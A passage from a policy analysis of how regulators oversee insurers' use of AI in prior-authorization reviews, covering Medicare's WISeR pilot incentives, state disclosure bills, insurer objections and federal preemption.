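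A readiness review seems a particularly good opportunity to watch physicians work. An official who watches a physician decide ten cases would see whether the screen opens on the record or on a proposed denial with a button beneath it. The physician would be more careful than usual while being watched, so the visit could show what the system lets her see but not how she normally works. MACPAC's wording leaves states to decide what plans must disclose, and a plan could satisfy a weak contract with a few pages about its principles.

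According to MACPAC, 25 states have adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI from the NAIC, which represents state insurance regulators. The NAIC is also piloting a tool to help examiners find where insurers use AI and where it might go wrong. The tool could improve on the NAIC's earlier survey, which relied on insurers' own answers and didn't ask how often reviewers reject the software's suggestions. An examiner with access to the company could ask for that number.

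Public Citizen's model law, like California's statute, gives an examiner a list to check a file against, but it doesn't by itself produce figures the public could compare.

### Medicare's own pilot

Traditional Medicare, which requires prior authorization for few services, began testing AI review in January 2026. In the pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), technology companies screen requests from six states for selected services, including certain skin substitutes and knee operations. CMS requires a licensed clinician, not the software, to make any decision that a request does not meet Medicare's coverage rules.

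CMS pays each company a share of the spending that its reviews prevent, adjusted for its performance on measures of process, clinical outcomes, and patient and provider experience. Suppose a company's share is 10% and its software proposes to refuse a $20,000 implant. The company may earn $2,000 if its clinician agrees, but it earns nothing on that case if she overrides the proposal. Her salary may not depend on the outcome, but the company decides how many cases she gets and whether to keep her. This puts pressure on her to agree, even though a clinician is named on every refusal.

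The performance adjustment could counteract this incentive if it penalized wrongful refusals heavily enough. CMS would have to find those refusals, and a measure based on appeals would miss any that nobody contests. Savings wouldn't reveal them either, because a wrongful refusal saves Medicare as much as a correct one. CMS is unusually well placed to do better because it wrote the companies' terms and runs the program. It could insert test cases into their queues and have outside specialists re-review a random sample of refusals. It could also pay a flat fee per review, which would remove the incentive but also the companies' motive for finding waste.

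### What each measure bears on

The table matches the five conditions of a meaningful review (information, competence, independence, freedom to disagree and responsiveness) with the figures and records that regulators require or others have proposed.

| Measure | Who requires or proposes it | Condition it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests denied | CMS, required | None |
| Mean and median turnaround | CMS, required | None, unless reported separately for denials |
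| Share of appeals that succeed | CMS, required; counts proposed | Responsiveness, weakly |
| Requests approved or denied through technology | H.R. 3514, as KFF described it | Responsiveness, weakly, through a rough override rate |
| Use of AI, or number of AI-aided denials | Maryland HB 1563; Washington SB 5395 | None, without the number of proposals |
| Access to the software | Texas and three other states | Responsiveness, if the state also tests reviewers |
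| Review time for each denial | New York bills | Freedom to disagree, because it requires time |
| Reviewer's credentials | New York bills; the AMA's model bill | Competence |
| Summary or actual record | New York bills | Information |
| Plans' testing and oversight of automation | MACPAC | Depends on what the state asks for |

The last column doesn't include independence, and its entries for responsiveness are all indirect. None of these rules or bills requires an insurer to report its catch rate. This may be partly because legislators have concentrated on data that insurers already hold, such as names, times and totals, while a catch rate has to be measured with a test.

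### Insurers' objections

One Medicaid plan told MACPAC that states differ in how they review and approve new technology, and that satisfying each state takes substantial time and money. A state official said that the 2024 federal rule had already strained budgets and staff. Another plan argued that new federal restrictions could stop it from finding faster ways to approve care, just as decision deadlines are getting shorter.

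The complaint about differing state rules is reasonable. If New York counts review time from the opening of the file and another state subtracts idle minutes, an insurer has to calculate two figures, and nobody can compare them. A common federal definition would be cheaper for insurers and more useful to regulators. Plans, vendors and doctors' representatives told MACPAC they want standard federal rules for testing and safety.

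Patient advocates told MACPAC that insurers and review companies often cite intellectual property when they refuse to let others examine their tools. This objection has some merit against the New York bills, which would make insurers give a patient's doctor the algorithm and details of the data used to train it. Few doctors could use the algorithm, but a competitor might be able to. The objection hardly applies to reporting how long a physician spent on a file or whether she opened it, because neither reveals how the software works.

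The concern that reporting could slow approvals also applies to some measures more than others. Software could still approve requests in seconds under every proposal in the table, because only denials would need a signed statement or a recorded review time.

### The push to override state AI laws

The states' efforts may conflict with the Trump administration's campaign to have the courts or Congress override state AI laws. If Congress did so without setting a federal standard for coverage reviews, insurers would no longer face the conflicting state rules they complain about, but they would still lack the common rules many of them want.

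Congress has generally left insurance to the states. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute normally displaces a state insurance law only if the federal statute specifically relates to insurance. A broad federal ban on state AI laws might therefore leave in place some state rules on coverage review, depending on its wording, and courts would probably have to decide which ones.

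Much of the New York bill would be less exposed to preemption than its title suggests. The bill would require data on review time and a signed statement of the reviewer's credentials, how long she spent and what she read for every denial, whether or not the insurer used AI. Only the notices, tests and disclosures about algorithms are specific to AI. A legislature worried about preemption could pass the reviewer requirements as ordinary insurance law and put the AI provisions in a separate bill. The state could then still collect data on reviewers even if it lost the right to ask which denials the software had proposed.
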